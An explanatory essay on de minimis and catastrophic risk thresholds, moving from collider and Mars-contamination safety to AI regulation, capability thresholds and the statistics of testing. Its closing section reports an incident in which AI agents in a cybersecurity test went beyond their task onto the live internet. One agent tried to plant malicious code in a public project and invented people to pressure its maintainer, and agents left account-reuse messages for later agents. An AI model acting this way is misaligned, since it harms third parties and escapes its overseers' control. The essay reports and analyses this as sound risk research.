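Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. These two figures are not enough to give an answer. One also has to assume how likely the disaster is if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues suppose that this is one in a thousand as well:

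(1 in 1 billion × 0.999) + (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000) ≈ 1 in 1 million

The risk is now about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. But the extra assumption largely determines the result:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 2 in 1 billion |
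| 0 | about 1 in 1 billion |

As evidence of how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals do. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far higher than the risk they reported.

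After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning about its safety. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however often planets are destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, they still put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion a year. This is a reason not to assume that every error in a safety argument means the risk is serious.

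Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

Whether 0.15% is too low depends on how much of the reasoning counts as "the argument". If only the dense-star calculation is wrong, a disaster still requires that extra dimensions of the right kind exist, that black holes do not evaporate and that they nevertheless lose their charge. Suppose, for illustration, that these conditions are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance of holding. Then the chance of disaster given a flaw is at most one in a million, and the expected toll is less than one death. If "the argument" includes all the reasons for doubting these conditions, a flaw might undermine those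 reasons too, and 0.15% is much harder to defend.

Ord and colleagues accept that layers of this kind help, and praise Giddings and Mangano for using them. They also address the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is safe. They reply that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out.

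Only better checking or a separate argument can reduce the second term, not a lower figure in the report. Ord and colleagues recommend having independent groups repeat the calculations and a "red team" try to show that the activity is dangerous.

### Contaminating other planets, and this one

Space agencies have had numerical limits since 1964. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, was worried that microbes from Earth would contaminate Mars and other worlds before anyone could study them. The National Academies' *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) quotes the two limits that it accepted:

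- a probability below 1 in 10,000 that a spacecraft meant to land or enter an atmosphere carries a single living organism
- a probability of at most 3 in 100,000 that an unsterilized spacecraft meant to fly past or orbit a planet hits it by accident.

Both figures limit an early step in the chain that could lead to harm, rather than the harm itself. An organism aboard a lander might still die on the way or never escape from the hardware. COSPAR limited the early step because engineers can influence it. They can clean and heat the hardware and sample it for microbes, or choose a flight path that misses the planet if an engine fails. The European standard, ECSS (2019), therefore has separate requirements for the probability of impact and the probability of contamination.

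These calculations can go wrong as well. Ord and colleagues mention that NASA lost a Mars orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. COSPAR had written its accidental-impact limit for that kind of spacecraft. The limits also apply to each spacecraft separately, so a hundred landers that each just met the first limit would together have about a 1% chance of carrying at least one organism.

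COSPAR is still revising its approach and has described new probability-based assessments for icy worlds in the outer solar system (COSPAR, 2025). These assessments use the lowest temperature at which Earth life can multiply, because some brines stay liquid below −40°C but are too salty to live in.

Material returned from Mars is a hazard to people on Earth. For missions that might bring back something alive, COSPAR (2021) forbids any destructive impact on return and requires containment of unsterilized material and of hardware that touched Mars. Mission planners have commonly turned these requirements into a target of less than a one in a million chance of releasing a single unsterilized particle.

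One in a million would be far too loose a limit on worldwide catastrophe by Kent's standard. But for a released particle to cause such a catastrophe, it would also have to contain something alive, which would have to survive on Earth, spread and do serious damage. The European Science Foundation (2012) treated the steps from release to harm as a separate question. Engineers can test a seal or drop a capsule from a height, but nobody can put reliable numbers on the later steps. Once the samples are in a laboratory, scientists would also have to decide whether they are safe to let out. Cowing (2026) reports in *Mars Sample Return Campaign* that a team assembled by NASA and the European Space Agency has proposed a protocol for this.

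### Who could have said no

The cases differ in what people relied on and in who made the judgment:

| Activity | Main basis for going ahead | Number | Who assessed the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | Physical argument | Compton's three in a million, with no known source | The project's own scientists |
| RHIC | Physical argument, backed by the Moon and stars | Bounds on strangelets from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000 | Physicists commissioned by the laboratory, and others |
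| LHC | Physical argument | None for black holes | Mostly CERN physicists, then CERN's scientific advisers |
| Landing on other worlds | Numerical limit | 1 in 10,000 for an organism aboard (1964) | Space agencies, using COSPAR's limits |
| Return of Mars samples | Containment | Target of 1 in a million for release | Space agencies, using COSPAR's policy |

Four of the five people who wrote the LHC safety review worked in CERN's own theory division. A policy committee of 20 external scientists checked the review, but the committee's role was to advise the CERN Council. The Council could have stopped the LHC, but it was hardly neutral, because it represents the governments that paid for the machine. John Ellis, one of the reviewers, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter. He may well be right about the physics, but a review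 is a poor safeguard if its outcome is known in advance.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that no lawsuit over the LHC had led to a ruling on whether it was safe. CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland and France, and a federal court in Hawaii dismissed one suit against the US Department of Energy for lack of jurisdiction. American agencies are also hard to sue over their own experiments. The law that lets people claim damages from the federal government does not cover policy judgments of this kind, and damages are useless after a disaster that kills everyone. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) contrasts this freedom with the treatment of private companies, against which EPA and FDA often act over one-in-a-million risks.

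Johnson wants judges to hear such cases. They could ask whether the theory is likely to change, whether the work was careful and whether the experts had a stake in the answer, even though they could not recalculate the physics. A judge who did this badly might block harmless research for years, but that seems a smaller danger than having nobody outside the project with the power to stop it.

Planetary protection is a partial exception. COSPAR doesn't run the missions whose risks it limits, and its Bureau and Council vote on changes to the policy. Only governments can stop a launch, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes them responsible for what their agencies and private companies do in space. COSPAR (2024) added the article on this responsibility to the policy's preamble, at a time when companies were proposing their own sample-return missions. The arrangement is weak, but it sets limits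 before anyone proposes a particular mission, as Kent wanted for colliders, so the people who want to fly the mission do not choose what counts as safe enough.

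## Thresholds now used for AI risks

AI developers mostly set their own risk thresholds, whereas COSPAR sets limits for missions that others fly. Legislators have specified which developers must set thresholds and which kinds of disaster they must consider. Developers usually define the thresholds by what a model can do rather than by how likely it is to hurt anyone.

### Computing power as a first filter

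The EU and two American states first look at how much computation was used to train a model. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its developer must test it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

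California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) share most of their definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but isn't a "frontier model" in either state.

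Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk but still recommend it as an initial filter, because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training. One gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. An earlier New York State Senate bill covered models distilled from a frontier model, however much computation their training used. The final definition counts fine-tuning and other modifications but doesn't mention distillation.

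Both states add a second filter based on revenue, as a measure of what a company can afford. Only a developer that took in more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, must publish a safety framework and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. California's legislators conceded that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and told a state agency to review the computing and revenue definitions every year from 2027.

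### Europe's exemption for insignificant risks

The EU AI Act also has a rule that looks more like a de minimis threshold. The Act lists uses of AI, such as hiring, education and access to credit, that count as high-risk and will carry extra duties once that part of the law applies. A system for a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for departures from earlier decisions, and preparatory work. It never covers a system that profiles people.

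Software that converts job applications into a standard format could qualify, but software that ranks the applicants could not. The developer itself judges whether its software qualifies and must document that judgment.

The phrase "significant risk" recalls the benzene case, but the burden of proof is reversed, because an AI developer can declare a risk insignificant and it is then up to the regulator to object. Nobody has to estimate a probability. The exemption depends on the system's role in each decision, not on how many decisions it affects. If the formatting software dropped a line of work history from 1 in 1,000 applications, and employers ran 10 million applications through it, 10,000 people would be affected.

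*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that companies may game categories like these to reduce their obligations. General-purpose systems make this easier because they don't fit neatly into one category. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce residual risk until it is "acceptable", which is again a matter of judgment because the Act sets no numerical threshold.

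### A floor on severity

In California and New York, a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
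- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A floor on severity is a different filter from a floor on probability. It excludes harms that are too small, however likely they are, whereas the thresholds in food and reactor regulation exclude harms that are too unlikely. Take three invented hazards, and suppose that all of them involve conduct on the list. The last column applies a probability floor of 1 in 100,000 a year:

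| Hazard | Expected deaths a year | More than 50 casualties at once? | Above the probability floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 in 10 chance of an incident that kills 40 people | 4 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 separate incidents a year that kill one person each | 5,000 | No | Yes |
| A 1 in 1 million chance of an incident that kills 1 million | 1 | Yes | No |

The two filters give opposite results for every hazard. The severity floor includes the hazard with the fewest expected deaths and excludes the one with by far the most. That makes some sense in a law about catastrophes, since other laws deal with ordinary crimes and accidents. But these laws don't require anyone to assess a model for harm made up of many small incidents, such as thousands of frauds that each take $1 million.

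The word "material" may exclude some risks because they are improbable. Neither state defines it, so a developer could argue that a 1 in 1 million chance is too small to be material, and a court might agree. An earlier version of the RAISE Act excluded improbable risks more explicitly. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that version as requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. On an ordinary reading, that would have excluded most of the AI disasters people worry about, because few of them are probable.

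The casualty threshold looks no more principled than other round figures in safety law. A draft of SB 53 that the California State Assembly analyzed set the floor at more than 100 people, and the floor in the early New York bill differed by at most one person. Both final versions use 50. California's yearly review does not cover this figure.

The threshold for reporting incidents is lower. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and even one person is injured as a result, the developer must notify the state within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. The states can therefore learn of smaller harms from loss of control after they happen, even though developers did not have to look for them beforehand.

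### Capability thresholds

The state laws require large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model *could* pose a catastrophic risk. Developers choose these thresholds themselves, and the laws set no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

Developers usually choose capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. For example, a threshold might be the ability to guide a person with basic training through making a known biological weapon. A model below that level needs no extra safeguards, but one above it may go ahead only if the developer has adequate protections, such as tighter security or filters that block dangerous requests. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some companies, including Meta, use a threshold as the point at which to stop development or withhold a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI use a series of thresholds that require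 increasingly strict safeguards.

Capability thresholds are popular because developers can test for them. Estimating risk would also require knowing how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society could resist them. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues complained that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and ignored how likely that was. They thought this could make thresholds too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse a model had no access to it. Ignoring likelihood could also make a threshold too lax if many people want to misuse the model.

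Koessler and colleagues found no company with clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The closest they found was Google's 2018 promise to proceed with materially risky applications only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which they called a very vague risk threshold. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still described capability thresholds as the usual practice. Some developers now link a capability to a scenario of harm, but this mostly shows that the harm is possible.

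Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires them to set explicit criteria for accepting risk and to include a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at solving half of a set of dangerous laboratory problems, and its model solves 45%. If better tools could add ten percentage points, the developer should treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Developers often leave out such margins.

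### What a verdict of "low" rests on

Developers report their conclusions in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. California and New York require large developers to summarize their assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card, but neither state requires a probability. Numbers are optional under the European code. A developer may give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, rate a risk as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or call it "moderate".

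A "low" rating can therefore mean at least two things: the model failed the dangerous tasks in testing, or it passed them and the developer trusts its safeguards. Risk managers call the first low inherent risk and the second low residual risk. A low residual risk may suddenly become high if someone steals the model or finds a way around the filters.

Even good test results provide little information about very small probabilities. If a model fails a dangerous task in all of 300 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million attempts, all of them failures. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on who attempts the task and what else has to go right for them. AI developers have nothing like FDA's list of known carcinogens from which to estimate these other factors.

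Ziosi and colleagues report that a small change in the wording of a prompt can alter test results, and that testers may give a model less time or worse tools than later users will. Most tests also examine one model by itself. Studies that measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task are more informative, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes a security risk.

A "low" rating is a structured expert judgment. It may well be correct, and giving a vague rating can be more honest than making up a number. But it can't show that a risk is below a numerical threshold, because nobody has calculated a number for the risk to compare with the threshold.

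### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a chosen baseline. This is reasonable because a model that repeats dangerous instructions already available in a library book may add very little risk.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline, and developers use different ones. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. To see how much this can matter, suppose that releasing a new model would put the yearly chance of a certain attack at 2%, and that the developer will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points. (All the figures are invented.)

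| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Marginal risk | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without AI tools | 1% | 1 point | No |
| The company's previous model is the best available | 1.7% | 0.3 points | No |
| A competitor's newest model is the best available | 1.95% | 0.05 points | Yes |

The risk to the public is 2% in every row. A company that compares itself with its competitors can release the model, and the competitors can then use that model as the baseline for their next release. If 20 successive releases each added 0.1 percentage points, a 1% risk would reach 3% even though every release had passed. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning about this "boiling frog" dynamic, which is the thousand small hazards problem spread over time.

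Koessler and colleagues raise a related worry about *expected* releases. If each company assumes that its rivals will soon release something just as dangerous, it can conclude that its own model makes almost no difference, and all of them may behave recklessly.

California and New York avoid part of this problem. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use the exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot already provides the same information. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't set a baseline for a model that carries out an attack by itself.

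### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want companies to start by setting a risk threshold. An example might be that the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The company would then build a risk model, which sets out the steps from a capability to the harm, and use it to find the capability at which the risk becomes too great. The company would make most decisions by testing for that capability.

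Here is how this might work for a biological weapon, again with invented numbers. Ten groups a year try to make one, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through every stage. The yearly risk is about:

10 × 1 in 10,000 = 0.1%

Suppose the company's risk threshold is a rise of 0.2 percentage points. A model that doubles the chance of success at one stage doubles the overall risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, a rise of 0.1 points, which is within the threshold. A model that does this at two stages quadruples the risk to 0.4%, a rise of 0.3 points, which exceeds it. The company would therefore set its capability threshold at substantial help with two stages.

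But if 50 groups are trying, the starting risk is 0.5%, and doubling the chance at even one stage adds 0.5 percentage points. The capability threshold is then too lax, for a reason unrelated to the AI model. An intelligence agency might know the number of groups, but the company probably doesn't.

This is why Koessler and colleagues advise that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not yet determine them. A company that crossed one could have to tell its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or bring in outside testers. The company would also weigh expert judgment and ordinary principles of safe design. Koessler and colleagues would give the thresholds more weight as risk estimates improved.

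There is still a good case for writing the numbers down. A company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, once a model is ready for release, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Measuring different risks in the same unit can also show a company that it tolerates far more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without having meant to. The danger is that a company will understate the risk to get under the limit. To guard against this, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final estimate.

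Someone still has to choose the limit. Copying other industries doesn't help much, because their limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion. It also matters which hazards a limit covers. American rocket-launch rules once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and regulators replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A company that applied the combined limit to each hazard separately would allow about three times the risk.

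### Risk models since 2024

Researchers have since tried to build the models that this approach needs. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and others that splits an attack scenario into steps, estimates how often each step succeeds without AI, uses test scores to judge how much a model would help, and combines the results into one estimate. Researchers have applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Rodriguez and colleagues identify the most expensive steps in an attack and assess how much cheaper AI makes them. Wisakanto and colleagues borrow methods from aerospace and nuclear engineering, working forward from capabilities and backward from harms.

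Cybercrime is a sensible place to start estimating AI risks because it happens often enough to provide data. A model of ransomware attacks on small businesses can begin with real attack rates and losses. Loss of control over an AI system has little relevant history, so estimates must come mostly from experts. Ziosi and colleagues think the field still lacks agreement on how to combine test scores, incident reports and usage data, and consider the whole practice immature compared with that in other industries.

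Adding up the results is even harder. In their frameworks, companies mostly assess biological, cyber and other risks one at a time and don't state a total. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether the usual methods of combining risks would work for AI, where one risk may be expressed as a probability of deaths and another as a threat to privacy.

### The dispute over reactors and aircraft

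At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought AI developers and regulators together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants disagreed about whether AI could have precise probability thresholds like those used in these two industries. Doubters pointed out that the most advanced AI systems are new by definition, keep changing, have little accident history and can perform almost any task. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people in that industry began to discuss thresholds.

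The reply is reasonable but limited, because engineers could break a reactor down into components such as pumps and valves, and they agreed on what counted as core damage. An AI model has no comparable components, and people find new uses for it after its release.

Another difficulty is that a threshold set per unit of use allows more disasters as use grows. American aviation regulators want failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. For a chatbot, the equivalent unit might be a conversation. A service that handled a billion conversations a day could then average one disaster a day and still meet the same standard.

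Participants also warned that precise figures can hide the value judgments behind them, which is a reason to be open about who chose a figure and why. The same applies to capability thresholds. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, governments commonly define acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet it. They wrote that AI developers mostly governed themselves. The state laws have since made some of this self-government compulsory and public, but developers still set the level of acceptable risk.

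### Too high, or low enough to ignore

Nearly all of these proposals concern how much risk is too much. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* uses risk limits for bridges, dams, aircraft and rockets to argue that AI developers accept far too much danger. It also expresses distrust of any developer who produced a tiny probability "backed up by clever experiments". Even if everyone adopted such a limit, risks just below it may still deserve attention.

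Koessler and colleagues describe a framework with a second, lower threshold, below which a company need do nothing more, but they don't propose a figure for it. The closest equivalents in existing practice exclude some risks without measuring them. These are the European exemption, the American exclusion of public information, and the rule that a model below a capability threshold needs no extra safeguards.

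The NRC sets thresholds for reactors as a share of background risk, but the EU Act, its code of practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the company practices that Koessler and Ziosi describe set no such threshold for AI. Koessler and colleagues advise against stating marginal risk in relative terms, because the same percentage increase is far more serious for a common cause of death than for a rare one. They compare heart attacks with shark attacks. If heart attacks killed 100,000 people a year and sharks killed 10, a 5% rise in each would mean 5,000 extra heart attack deaths a year and one extra shark death every two years.

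## Whether a share-of-risk screen suits AI harms

An agency could write a reactor-style screen for AI that compares the risk of death an AI system adds with the risk of the same kind of death that people already face. If the system added no more than 0.1% to that existing risk for the average person exposed, the agency would impose no new safeguards on systems of that type.

There is a reasonable argument for applying a share-of-risk screen to AI harms. A woman whose yearly risk of accidental death rises from 5 in 10,000 to 5.005 in 10,000 has no reason to live any differently, which is roughly what the NRC said about people near a reactor. Officials can't study every use of every model, so they have to set some aside. The screen would also provide a public number, which is missing now. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on a tolerable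 level of AI risk, so companies can use the language of safety engineering while measuring themselves against thresholds that nobody can verify.

The argument carries over from reactors to AI only if six things are true:

1. The agency can name the people exposed.
2. Those people already face a known rate of the same harm.
3. Somebody can estimate probabilities close to the threshold.
4. Different sources of risk do not add up on the same people.
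5. Each person's risk of death captures most of what matters.
6. If the agency dismisses a hazard by mistake, it can reopen the case in time.

Reactors meet these conditions fairly well, although the spent fuel pools strained the fifth. AI systems differ so much from one another that it helps to test the conditions on particular cases:

- **Triage tool.** Software in a hospital emergency department ranks patients by urgency, and a nurse checks each ranking.
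- **Chatbot.** A billion people use it, and very rarely it gives advice that kills someone, for example by saying that two medicines are safe together.
- **Pathogen.** A model helps someone make a germ that can start an epidemic.
- **Loss of control.** An AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, and they can't stop it.

### Who is exposed, and what they already face

A hospital has a record of every patient its triage tool ranks. A chatbot's owner knows who the account holders are, but not who else the answers affect, such as a child whose father asked about a fever or a friend who received an answer as a screenshot. Still, an estimate of the number of people affected might be right to within a factor of two or three.

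A pathogen or a loss of control can harm people who don't use AI at all. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI threshold may have to cover harm anywhere in the world. An agency can do that by counting everyone alive as exposed, but then it needs to know what share of them the event would kill. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an engineered epidemic. Nobody can say in advance whether the epidemic would kill closer to 820 people or 820 million. At 820 deaths, the average person's added risk is 1 in 100 billion a year, which is 50,000 times below the reactor threshold of 5 in 10 million. At 820 million, it is 1 in 100,000 a year, or 20 times the threshold.

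The background rate is a more immediate problem. A hospital can count from its records the patients who died because staff underrated their urgency, but for the chatbot the agency would have to choose among several possible rates. If it uses all accidental deaths, at 5 in 10,000 a year, a share of 0.1% allows the chatbot to cause 500 deaths a year among its billion users. If it uses only accidental poisonings, at 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), the same share allows 100. The fairest comparison would be the rate of deaths caused by bad advice from websites and relatives, but it is hard to see who would collect it.

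Natural epidemics provide a background rate for the pathogen, but a poor one, since an existing danger doesn't justify adding another.

Loss of control has no historical rate. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that it creates, such as an AI system going rogue. For a risk that AI creates, the background rate is zero, so any share of it is also zero and the screen would forbid any risk. If the agency instead uses the risk of extinction by asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year, a 0.1% share is 1 in a trillion. If it uses the risk of accidental death, the share is 5 in 10 million. The second limit is 500,000 times the first, and the agency would have no basis in the AI system itself for choosing between them.

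### What a clean test can show

Developers learn about an AI system mainly by running it. Suppose it has the same probability p of causing harm in every trial. The chance that N independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves reasonably possible, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), which proposes a framework for evaluating AI systems, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, both apply it to AI:

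| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 |
| about 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| about 6 million | 5 in 10 million |

If one of N trials produces a harmful answer, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/N, so the developer needs about 4.7 million trials to show a rate below one in a million.

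Kaur, who works in the research arm of a security firm, looked at eight widely used sets of test questions for AI models. The largest has 2,100 questions, so a perfect score shows only that the rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 700. For common harms, such tests are useful. A few hundred clean trials are good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave as often as once in 100 answers. But an agency can learn almost nothing from such a test about a one-in-a-million harm, because a dangerous model would nearly always pass.

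A test that finds no failures is informative only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that researchers who detect no side effects cannot conclude that a drug has none, and says they should ask how thoroughly anyone looked, at how many patients and for how long. The rule of three can also overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody saw in the trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For example, zero cases among 100 patients gives an upper bound of 3%, which reflects the size of the trial more than the risk of the drug.

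### Trials that are not independent, and users who are not typical

The 3/N rule assumes independent trials, but testers often write one dangerous request and then produce variations on it, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. With 25 versions of each request and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, three million trials provide about as much information as 880,000 independent ones. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each building on the reply to the last, the whole exchange counts as one trial.

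The test also has to resemble real use. Kaur compared the requests in two popular test sets with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the test requests were about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This doesn't make the tests bad, since they imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. But a clean result on one kind of request can't be used to limit estimates of harm from another kind unless there is a reason to connect the two.

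For the chatbot, the numbers depend on the unit of risk. Suppose each user has one conversation a day and the agency allows an added risk of 5 in 10 million a year. The chance of a fatal answer must then be below about 1 in 730 million per conversation:

5 in 10 million ÷ 365 ≈ 1 in 730 million

Showing this directly would take about 2.2 billion clean trials. After release, a billion users would produce that many conversations in just over two days, but the developer would rarely learn the outcomes, because a person who takes the wrong pills does not report back to the chatbot. The developer could test for dangerous advice instead of deaths. If one dangerous answer in 1,000 led to a death, about 2.2 million trials would be enough, but the one-in-1,000 figure would be a guess.

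This method also fails for someone trying to make a pathogen, because he isn't a random user and can keep asking. If the model's safeguards have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each attempt, independently each time, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A test that samples ordinary conversations would therefore make the safeguards look reliable even though they are weak against him.

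Developers also must account for failures they haven't thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical method for estimating the chance that the next animal seen belongs to a new species. In its classic form, the estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If testers run 10,000 sessions and five kinds of failure each appear exactly once, the chance that the next session produces a new kind is about 5 in 10,000.

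Li and colleagues turn this into an upper bound that a developer can check after every session, stopping when it is low enough, without invalidating the result. On records of real coding sessions, it gave tighter limits than simpler methods. The basic method requires test sessions drawn at random from the mix of tasks the system will meet in use. They extend it to a different mix, provided the developer knows how the two differ. The bound limits the chance of *any* new failure, and a new way of crashing a program counts the same as a new way of attacking a hospital. A low bound therefore gives little information about how severe the worst unknown failures could be.

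The triage tool escapes most of these problems because the hospital can break the risk into steps and measure each one. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 patients now die because staff underrate their urgency, so that a 0.1% share is 5 in 10 million. Suppose also that the tool underrates a critically ill patient once in 10,000 arrivals, that the nurse misses one in 20 of these errors, and that one in 10 of the patients affected dies:

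1 in 10,000 × 1 in 20 × 1 in 10 = 5 in 10 million

The tool just meets the threshold. All these figures are invented, and they leave out patients whom the tool would save. The hospital can run the tool on 300,000 old records with known outcomes, where it should find about 30 errors. It can also plant wrong rankings in a drill to see how many the nurses catch. The drill has to use the kind of mistake the tool really makes, because nurses may also overlook patients who look healthier than they are.

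The hospital also needs to know how the tool passed. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may already have adjusted a system to pass such a test. For example, a triage tool could avoid underrating any patient's urgency by labelling every patient urgent, but it would then be useless for triage.

### Ten test runs out of 122

Some failures of AI systems are common enough to count. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network and was run 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet, in 19 separate ways. The worst agent tried to insert malicious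 code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Ten out of 122 is 8%, but the total hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
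| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even the clean runs prove little. By the 3/N rule, 44 of them would allow a rate of up to about 7%.

AISI chose test conditions that ordinary users never get. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and ran them without the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the most that the models could do. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

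The 8% figure counts attempts rather than harms, and for the reasons above it is not the rate at which AI agents attack people in deployment. AISI could not say how likely the behavior would be in other settings. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic later restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the transcript, the model began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Mythos 5's rate is therefore 21% or 83%, depending on where the count starts.

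A risk estimate can just as easily be too low. Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents, and had its model Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. The review found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. All four came from cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built, in which the models had internet access by mistake after being told that they had none. The rate in those tests must have been much higher than the rate across all the reviewed transcripts, which was about 1 in 2 million and close to the range of a reactor threshold. The transcripts also don't show how often ordinary users will create similar conditions.

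AISI's test showed that the behavior occurred far more often than one time in a million in at least one realistic setting. An agency that had dismissed it as negligible would have been wrong about that setting.

### The same public, many times over

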